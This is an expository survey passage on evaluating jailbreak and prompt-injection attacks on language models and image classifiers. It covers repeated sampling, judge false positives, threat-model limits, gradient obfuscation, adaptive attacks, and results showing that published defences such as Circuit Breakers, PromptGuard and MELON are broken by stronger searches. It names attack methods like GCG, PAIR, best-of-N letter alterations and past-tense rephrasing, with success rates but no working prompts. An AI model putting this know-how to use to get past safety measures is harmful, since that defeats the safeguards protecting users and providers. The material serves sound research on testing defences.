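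Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request, and a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce more such text than one of 0.8. But even by the informal estimate, about two fifths of the requests eventually got a harmful answer without any jailbreak.

Repetition helps much less against some models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave competing attacks equal numbers of queries and included plain requests as a baseline. They used 100 requests, a temperature of 1 and the HarmBench classifier. The table shows the success rates of the plain requests.

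| Queries per request | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% | 11% | 9% |

With five queries each, three well-known attacks that ask the model to play a character scored 0% or 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which is worse than repeating the plain request. An attack that disguises the request did far better than this baseline, scoring 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4 with 36 queries. Repeating the plain request is therefore a useful check on weak attacks, but it doesn't account for the success of strong ones. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a tougher baseline, the attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which makes small random changes to the request, such as altering capital letters, before each attempt.

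### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If the judge wrongly accepts a share f of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of K failures with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 1%, this is 39.5% for 50 responses and 98% for 392. An attack that never succeeds would therefore be credited with nearly every goal if it made 392 attempts at each.

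Real successes and false positives can be combined by using the formula from the previous section for the chance that the judge records a success on one response:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The recorded best-of-K rate for goals with this p is then 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose p is 0.1%, the judge's true positive rate is 0.90 and its false positive rate is 0.01. With 100 responses per goal, the attack really achieves 9.5% of the goals, but the judge records success on about two thirds.

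In practice, a judge may repeat the same mistake on similar responses. Its errors would then be concentrated on fewer goals, and the recorded rate would rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that the problem is still serious. A best-of-N attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, fell from first place to last after the correction for false positives.

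The audit recommends collecting several accepted responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. In the audit, 22% of accepted responses were harmful, so a single accepted response is probably a false positive. With ten accepted responses, the probability that at least one is a real success is 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%, again assuming independence. Beyer and colleagues' advice to check responses by hand applies especially to attacks that make many attempts.

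### Sampling error and small test sets

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR depends partly on which requests happen to be in the test set. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 requests. The standard error of the estimated rate is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √[0.5 × 0.5/150] ≈ 0.041

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Four times as many requests would make the interval about half as wide. Extra responses to the same requests can't replace new requests, since 100 responses to each of 50 requests still cover only 50 goals. Testers can compare two attacks more precisely by running both on the same requests and publishing the outcome for each request.

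Public lists of harmful requests typically contain between 100 and 500 entries, and researchers often use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159. If 25 of 50 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 36% to 64%. Many papers also don't explain how they chose their subset, so researchers must rerun an old attack to compare a new one with it. Using a subset therefore saves one team computing time but increases the total used across the field. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark include a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

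They also give reasons for using small test sets. With its default settings, GCG needs about 256,000 forward passes per request (runs of the model that each predict one next word) and 500 backward passes, which each take more computation. A list of 500 requests would take 128 million forward passes. Small sets let academic groups with little computing power test ideas quickly, and are often enough to detect a large effect. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 93% to 100%, which is precise enough to conclude that the defence has failed.

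Careful selection may help too. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that 100 well-chosen questions can reliably approximate a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with over 15,000 questions. Whether this would work for jailbreaks is less clear, because requests that are hard for one attack may be easy for another. Small sets are therefore adequate for showing that a defence breaks, but not for ranking two attacks whose success rates are ten percentage points apart. The argument that large sets take too much compute doesn't apply to tests of over-refusal, which need only one response per prompt.

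### What an attack costs

A fair comparison needs equal budgets, but a budget can be measured in several ways, including queries to the target model and total computation. GCG may send the target only one final query after its long search. PAIR uses up to 60 responses from the target and 60 from the model that rewrites the request. At 500 words or word fragments per response, that is about 60,000 forward passes, plus the judge's work. PAIR needs less computation than GCG but many more queries.

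Which attack is more efficient depends on the attacker's circumstances. Queries matter most to someone who pays for each one, or whose account the provider may close after many similar requests. Computation matters more to someone running the target model on their own hardware. Researchers have also compared attacks by running time on the same machines and by the price of using commercial models. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks, unless one attack is better on every measure. They found that GCG can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps than its default, so papers that test it only at the default make it look less efficient than it is.

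Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their main test on Vicuna, the nested-fiction attack had one response per request and scored 32%, while a rewriting attack ran five separate searches, each with up to five rounds of rephrasing, and scored 64%. They then allowed the fiction attack five responses and the rewriting attack a single search of up to five rounds. The fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. This doesn't prove that the fiction attack is better, because the smaller budget also removed four of the rewriting attack's five starting points, the two attacks still used different amounts of computation, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs.

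Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts would show such reversals directly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attack that uses a trained model to write suffixes started ahead of one that randomly alters letters, so a test with a single attempt would have ranked it higher. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had reached 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained model.

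Such a curve also shows how much effort a defence adds. If a defence cuts p from 1% to 0.1% on every goal, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same best-of-K rate. At K = 10,000, the best-of-K rate is close to 100% with or without the defence, so a tester who reported only that point would conclude that the defence did nothing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

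Measuring a best-of-1,000 rate takes up to 1,000 responses per goal, so researchers try to predict it from fewer. The obvious method tends to give answers that are too low. It estimates p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for each goal from 100 attempts, puts each estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^1000 and averages the results. A goal with p = 0.5% has about a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Its estimated p is then zero, although it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

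Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p across goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from all the goals together. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to

ASR(K) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(k)] × (k/K)^b

where k is the number of attempts actually made and b is estimated from the data. A larger b means that the remaining goals fall faster. If an attack has achieved 60% of the goals after 100 attempts and b is 0.3, the formula predicts that the remaining 40% will shrink to about 20% after 1,000, for a success rate of 80%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

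The formula is a power law, so the share of goals not yet achieved falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already fitted a similar law, −log(ASR) = aK^(−b), and used it to forecast success rates with a tenth of the samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. Others had reported that success rates eventually approach 100% faster than such a law predicts, and the paper argues that this faster rise may reflect the limited size of the test sets. Any finite list has a hardest goal, and if that goal's p is above zero, the share of goals not yet achieved must eventually shrink exponentially. Feng and colleagues' forecasts worked up to 1,000 attempts on 159 requests, which doesn't establish that they would work at a million. The forecasts also predict the successes the judge will record, including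 false positives.

A company releasing a model faces a related problem, because its users will send many different queries. If query i elicits a harmful response with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful response in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With equal probabilities, this reduces to the best-of-K formula. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates the highest probabilities from the ten most dangerous queries in a test. It fits a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, then extends the line to rarer queries. A test of 1,000 queries can then give an estimate for the most dangerous query in 100,000.

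In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities, so they needed no judge. This avoids false positives but misses answers that give the same information in other words. The line-fitting method's forecasts of the overall risk from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. For the most dangerous query, the line-fitting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time.

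The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, whereas companies may receive billions a day. The simulated attackers also never changed their approach in response to a refusal.

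## Setting limits on what the attacker may do

An attack success rate (ASR) is informative only if the threat model restricts the attacker, who could otherwise replace the picture with a different one. Researchers who study images therefore limit how much the altered picture may differ from the original.

They treat a picture as a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and write the attacker's changes to these numbers as δ₁ to δₙ. The ℓp norm measures the overall size of the changes:

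‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε

The pictures that satisfy this inequality form the ℓp ball of radius ε around the original. With p = 2, the norm is straight-line distance. As p approaches infinity, the largest change dominates the sum, and the norm becomes the largest change to any one value (the ℓ∞ norm). The usual limit of 8 steps on a scale of 255, written 8/255, is an ℓ∞ limit.

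The norm only roughly matches what people notice. Turning one black pixel white far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, although few people would see it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is also hard to see, yet for most pictures it is a large change under any ℓp norm.

Rando and colleagues call robustness within an ℓp ball necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. It is necessary because real attackers can usually do more than make small changes, so a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against real attackers too. An exception would be an attacker who can't set pixel values exactly, such as someone wearing a disguise in front of a camera.

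An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows why robustness within a set limit isn't sufficient. They tested the best defence of the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within its ℓ∞ limit, despite many attempts. By changing only the background and leaving the digit legible, they fooled the model on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, also typically caused an error within six tries.

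These attacks didn't refute the defence's original claim, which covered only changes within the limit. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to respect this distinction. An attack must stay within the stated limit to break a defence, though one outside it can show that the defence has little practical use.

### Why text has no obvious limit

Attackers may make only small changes to an image because the correct label depends on what the image shows. If an attacker turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct label, so the changes must be small enough not to alter the true label. Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks are different because a harmful answer is forbidden whatever the user typed. There is no original input from which to measure a distance, and testers almost always allow any text.

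The number of characters that differ between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

Allowing every input also allows attacks that reveal nothing. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. If the model complies, a judge that looks only at the response may record a success, but the user has gained nothing. This case is easy to exclude, but others are less clear, such as a user supplying most of a set of instructions and asking the model to correct the mistakes. No accepted standard sets how much of the answer an input may already contain.

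With chatbots, testers also lose a way of checking their own attacks. With images, they can raise ε until the attacker may change the picture completely. If an attack still fails, either it is faulty or the defence is hiding the model's weaknesses from it. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't carry over to chatbots. The attacker may already write anything, and breaking a model can still take considerable manual effort.

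### Levels of access

A threat model also has to state how much of the target model the attacker can see or change. The main levels are:

| Access | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's responses to chosen inputs, sometimes with a cap on their number |
| Output probabilities | Also how likely the model considered each possible next word |
| Weights | Also the model's internal values, from which an algorithm can compute promising changes to the input |
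| Permission to retrain | Also the ability to change the weights |

An attacker at one level can do everything that an attacker at the level above it in the table can do. If α* is again the success probability of the best permitted attack, then

α*(outputs) ≤ α*(probabilities) ≤ α*(weights) ≤ α*(retraining)

A model that withstands every attacker who has its weights also withstands every attacker who sees only its outputs, but the reverse doesn't follow. Suppose attackers who see only outputs succeed against one defence 10% of the time, and attackers with the weights succeed against another 30% of the time. Ranking the two defences requires testing both against attackers with the same access, because the first might fail completely once its weights leak, and the second might be almost unbreakable to attackers who see only its outputs.

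Measured rates don't always follow the inequality, because testers rarely find the best attack. Gilmer and colleagues found papers in which a defence appeared to hold up better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. They call this hardness inversion. Since an attacker with the weights can always ignore them, this is a sign that the stronger attack was badly designed or got stuck.

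Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each input, if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the model. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret too. A test in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs is then realistic for ordinary users, but it doesn't show what someone who stole the weights could do.

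Letting the attacker retrain the model made no sense for image classifiers, because the attacker could just train the model to get everything wrong. It does make sense for open-weight language models, since someone who wants one dangerous capability may not care if fine-tuning damages the rest of the model.

### Attempts to restore a limit

One proposal is to require that attacks look like ordinary text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or word fragments) occurs in a trillion tokens of text. From these counts they estimated P(b | a), the probability that token b follows token a. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then

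PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

A text's perplexity would be 1,000 if each token had one chance in 1,000 of following the one before it. The threat model allows an attack only if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of natural text meets. It also includes a measure of the computation spent on each attack.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 HarmBench requests. GCG mostly produces gibberish, and so does PRS, which combines a hand-written template with a random search for a string to add to the request. The limit cut the success rates of both to practically zero. After Boreiko and colleagues adapted all five attacks to the limit, the average rates were:

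| Attack | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG still did better than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. The common rule made it possible to compare the attacks, which could not be done from the separate papers. The table also shows that more access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, since GCG was the only one of the five that needed the model's weights.

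A stricter limit stops more attacks but blocks more legitimate users. When Boreiko and colleagues set it so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS's success rate on Llama 2 7B reached only about 25%, compared with 63% under the original limit. Even the original limit rejected 29% of the HarmBench requests in German and 69% in Finnish, but only 0.3% in English.

The threat model covers only single messages, so it excludes attacks spread over a conversation. It hardly restricts role-play and other attacks that are already fluent, and a request to repeat a harmful text would be allowed if the text were well written. A jailbreak copied from the internet also counts as using no computation. Boreiko and colleagues reply that such jailbreaks soon stop working because developers patch them.

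Another approach assumes a limit on where the attacker can add text. Erase-and-Check, a defence from 2023, assumes that the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request. It deletes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a filter on each shortened version. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter catches 92% of plain harmful requests, the defence catches at least 92% of them with any suffix of up to d tokens attached. This guarantee depends on how well the filter recognises plain requests, and it doesn't cover text added elsewhere.

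SmoothLLM, also from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines as failing exactly when at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this strict condition with a probability that the suffix fails. If the changes have an 80% chance of defeating the attack in each of ten copies, they have a 99.4% chance of defeating it in at least half of them. If the chance per copy is 20%, the figure falls to 3.3%.

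A fluent request that keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors is close to the second case, and it has no suffix to delete. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 such jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with Erase-and-Check. Differences this small mean little, since the rate also fell to 11.5% with a perplexity filter that detected none of the attacks.

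Researchers can also leave the input unlimited and simplify the attacker's goal. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, wrote 14 scenarios in which a model has to obey rules such as never revealing a secret key. A few lines of code can check the response, so the test needs no judge model. The trivial repetition attack also disappears, because a user who doesn't know the key can't ask the model to repeat it. Vicuna passed 70% of the tests that directly asked it to break a prohibition, but 17% when a GCG suffix was added to the requests.

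The program looks for an exact match, so a model that reveals the password with different capitalization still passes. The scenarios also don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with safety training did worse than the versions without it. Mu and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a model follows rules adequately. GPT-4 had a nearly perfect score but still failed 93 of the test cases, which were fairly easy.

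### The dispute over simplified problems

Rando and colleagues want more research on problems of this kind, arguing that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have little hope of solving vague ones. Schwinn and colleagues also want more of this research. They believe that attacks on language models are weak mainly because the search algorithms are weak, and that researchers can improve the algorithms without settling what counts as harmful. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which software can detect easily.

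They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the user enters a particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one is too weak. When an attack on an ordinary chatbot fails, the tester can't tell whether the attack was too weak or no successful input exists.

The opposing view is that attackers without limits are the actual security problem, and that researchers can spend years studying limited ones without making anyone safer. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in 2018 against the ℓp rule, which more than fifty papers on defences had adopted. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture visibly, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from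 scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The usual example in the papers was a stop sign altered slightly to confuse a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that some of this work could make systems less secure. Many of the defences they reviewed caused models to make more errors on unaltered pictures. An attacker who submitted ordinary pictures until the model misread one would therefore succeed more easily against the defended model.

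One of the coauthors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce the ℓp problem. He and his colleagues had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions mostly trained models directly on the ℓp measure, and they didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still thought research on small changes could be useful as basic science and might later help with security.

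Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own proposal. A simplified test leaves out the input filters, output filters and account monitoring that a real attacker has to get past in addition to the model. People, not algorithms, discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. A researcher who studied only attacks that add a suffix to the request would have missed this.

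The history of the ℓp rule supports part of each argument. Because the limit was explicit, later researchers could show that at least 18 published defences were weaker than reported. But the defences that held up within the limit gave little protection outside it. This suggests that simplified problems are useful for comparing attack algorithms and exposing bad defences, but that success on them is poor evidence that a product is secure. To test whether success carries over, Gilmer and colleagues propose listing several families of changes that preserve a picture's content, keeping some of them out of training, and then testing the defence on the held-out families.

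The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rando and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues and accept that the ℓp rule was only a proxy. They also think attacks on vaguely defined problems are worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear and immediate. Schwinn and colleagues present simplified problems as a complement to realistic tests.

Both sides also want researchers to state the purpose of their papers. Gilmer and colleagues ask authors either to base the attacker's limits on a real system or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes. Rando and colleagues distinguish between finding real vulnerabilities and improving scientific understanding, and want readers to judge each paper by its stated aim. By that standard, testing a defence only against short suffixes can be good science, but the result can't support a claim that the defence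 protects a chatbot from its users.

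## Searching for the strongest attack

A threat model sets out which inputs an attacker may use, but the tester still has to find the damaging ones. Every robustness figure therefore depends on how well the tester searched. In an example from the instructions for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defences, a model classifies 58% of 50 test pictures correctly under a simple attack and 54% under a better one. Both attacks use the same pictures and the same limit on changes to them.

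### Following the gradient

Image attackers usually search by following the gradient. They choose a loss function L, a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. For each colour value in the picture, the gradient of L gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one small update:

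new x = Proj[x + α × sign(∇L(x, y))]

Here x is the current picture, y is its true label and ∇L is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every colour value moves up or down by the step size α. Proj then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. Under the usual limit of 8 levels in either direction, a value that started at 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Attackers may repeat the update thousands of times.

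This search needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to one value almost never alters the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move. Some pictures within the limit may still fool the model, but PGD no longer finds them.

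Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three causes of such hidden gradients and a way round each:

- The defence includes a step g with no usable gradient, such as rounding. If g returns nearly the same picture it received, the attacker can run the whole defence as usual but compute the gradient as if g were absent.
- The defence makes random changes, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
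- The defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or enormous. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), chooses h so that the repeated computation leaves h(z) unchanged, and searches over z instead.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Staying within the original threat models, the researchers cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. These figures are for each defence alone, though some of the papers combined theirs with other training methods. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples. One kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, which didn't refute its claims.

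Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. The previous section described two of them: an attacker with less access does better than one with more, and an attack fails even when it is allowed to change the picture completely. The other three are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial examples the gradient search misses, and that allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate. Some researchers then began to treat checking for these signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that gradients can be hidden without producing any of them.

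### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned to beat a particular defence. In 2017 almost no papers on image defences included one, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these attacks were strong enough. They took thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. All but one of the teams behind the defences replied, and they agreed that the attacks worked. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

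The original tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Many also maximised the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, but the attacker's loss function measures only the classifier's mistakes. The pictures with the highest loss may be the ones the detector rejects, so even a perfect search would fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss function inconsistent. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

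Even so, researchers wanted a common test. AutoAttack, also from 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. RobustBench uses it to rank defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on other image sets. To keep out defences that hide their gradients, its maintainers ask for classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. They also invite adaptive attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

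Those additional attacks have changed some of the conclusions. The table shows four cases in which researchers added a defence to an already robust model. MeanSparse evens out small variations in a model's internal values, and the "neural ODE" defence adds a component based on differential equations. The figures are accuracy under attack, taken from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

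| Added defence | Original model | With the defence, under AutoAttack | With the defence, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each defence seems to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under a better attack. For MeanSparse, that attack used the 2018 trick of computing the gradient as if part of the model were simpler than it is. For the neural ODE, the tester attacked the original model and used the resulting pictures against the defended one. These results remove the evidence that the defences helped, but they don't show that the defences made the models worse, because nobody aimed an equally specialised attack at the originals.

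By April 2026 this competition had largely stopped. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, with 73.71% accuracy under attack, dated from 2024, and there were no newer entries. A model from 2018 scored 44%, and an ordinary undefended model scores 0%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on the same list in July. Their accuracy on unaltered pictures was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended models of the same or a similar design. Bunzel also names the first MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard already gave that model a lower score and ranked another first.

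Research on image defences continues outside the leaderboard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still relies on AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable test. AutoAttack is a good first check, but the table suggests that a gain of one or two points under it alone is little evidence of a more robust defence.

### Why the search is harder in text

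An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter but can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and an algorithm can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following the gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token. GCG, the suffix attack from earlier sections, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens. It then runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best.

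The attacker also has no formula for what they really want. "The response gives useful help with a harmful request" has no gradient, so gradient attacks usually aim for a fixed opening in which the model agrees to help. They minimise

L = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₘ)]

where t₁ to tₘ are the tokens of the opening and each P is the probability the model gives to that token after everything before it. The lower the loss, the likelier the opening. But a model can begin as the attacker hoped and then refuse, or help fully after beginning in other words. The loss function is inconsistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, and a better search algorithm doesn't fix that.

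The other obstacle is computation, since GCG has to run the model so many times for each request. Its results also depend heavily on its settings. Experts often find better attacks than these algorithms do. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is normal in computer security, where software mostly assists human attackers, and that attacks on image models were the exception.

Researchers have therefore tended to test language model defences either on a static test set of known attacks or with a general-purpose algorithm such as GCG, run with little compute and not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how defences for image models were tested a decade earlier.

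### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025, tested what happens when an attacker searches harder. They ran four kinds of search, all of which repeat the same loop: propose candidate inputs, score the results, and use the best to improve the next proposals.

For the gradient-based search, the researchers used GCG against only one defence, because they consider such attacks unreliable on text. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model made five attempts per session and received the target's response and a score after each one. It ran 32 sessions for each goal, and training adjusted its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model also received the methods section of the paper on the defence it was attacking.

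The third kind imitated evolution. One language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another rated the results from 1 to 10. Each attack could query the target up to 800 times. Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won extra money.

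Nasr and colleagues chose the searches they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand. The table shows the best result of the automated searches. For defences that can protect more than one model, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that stress the user's task or discourage harmful answers | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
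| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, PIGuard 71%, Model Armor 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate | Data Sentinel over 80%, MELON 89% |

The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign. The attack on Data Sentinel also shows how a short test can mislead. The attacker model's early attempts all failed, so a tester who stopped then would have seen only failures. Partway through training, the model found a few inputs that partly worked, and it then improved them rapidly.

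Keeping MELON's method secret helped a little, but most attacks still got through. The defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the target model, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with a full one.

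Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences. They followed each original paper's procedure, so they tested some defences on harmful requests from HarmBench and others on AgentDojo, a simulated assistant that handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy at the task the attacker substituted for the user's. The table therefore doesn't show that PIGuard is the best defence. Gemini also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

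The headline success rate of more than 90% also depends on the target model. Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo with four models each, and the evolutionary search succeeded at least 90% of the time in 14 of the 28 combinations. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, its success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. They believe that a larger budget would break that model too, but didn't show it. They left out defences in which the assistant commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would almost always fail in the scenarios they used, though such defences work only for some tasks. The study is strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, but it doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

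### What a static test set can show

The same experiments included AgentDojo's static attack, which never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model. Someone who added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran the static test could therefore have truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%.

A static test can also miss improvements. Spotlighting marks part of the text so that the model can tell trusted instructions from other content. With this defence, the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47%. The static test gave 0% with and without Spotlighting, so it could not have detected the difference. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, and the figures for the other three models support this. But the drop for GPT-5 Mini looks too large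 to be due to chance in the choice of 80 test cases, although results also vary between runs of the search.

Static sets have this weakness partly because their attacks are old. Each attack was included because it worked on some earlier model, and developers have since had time to train against it. Defence designers may also use the same attacks, or close relatives, to build the defence. RPO's protective prompt, for instance, was optimised against existing attacks. A low score then shows that the defence handles familiar attacks, but a high score is more informative, because a defence that fails against old, public attacks will fail against new ones too.

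A test described as adaptive may still be weak. *APEX* (October 2026), a defence for AI agents, reports that adaptive attacks had a 0% success rate on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, APEX's developers also tried an automated attack that barely improved on the benchmark's original ones, and they left it out of their reported stress tests. They acknowledge that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks.

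### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. An obvious objection is that most real attackers have little money or patience, and a provider may close an account after a few dozen suspicious requests. A defence that stops everyone except determined experts is worth having, yet it fails a test that measures only whether it can be broken. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they think filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

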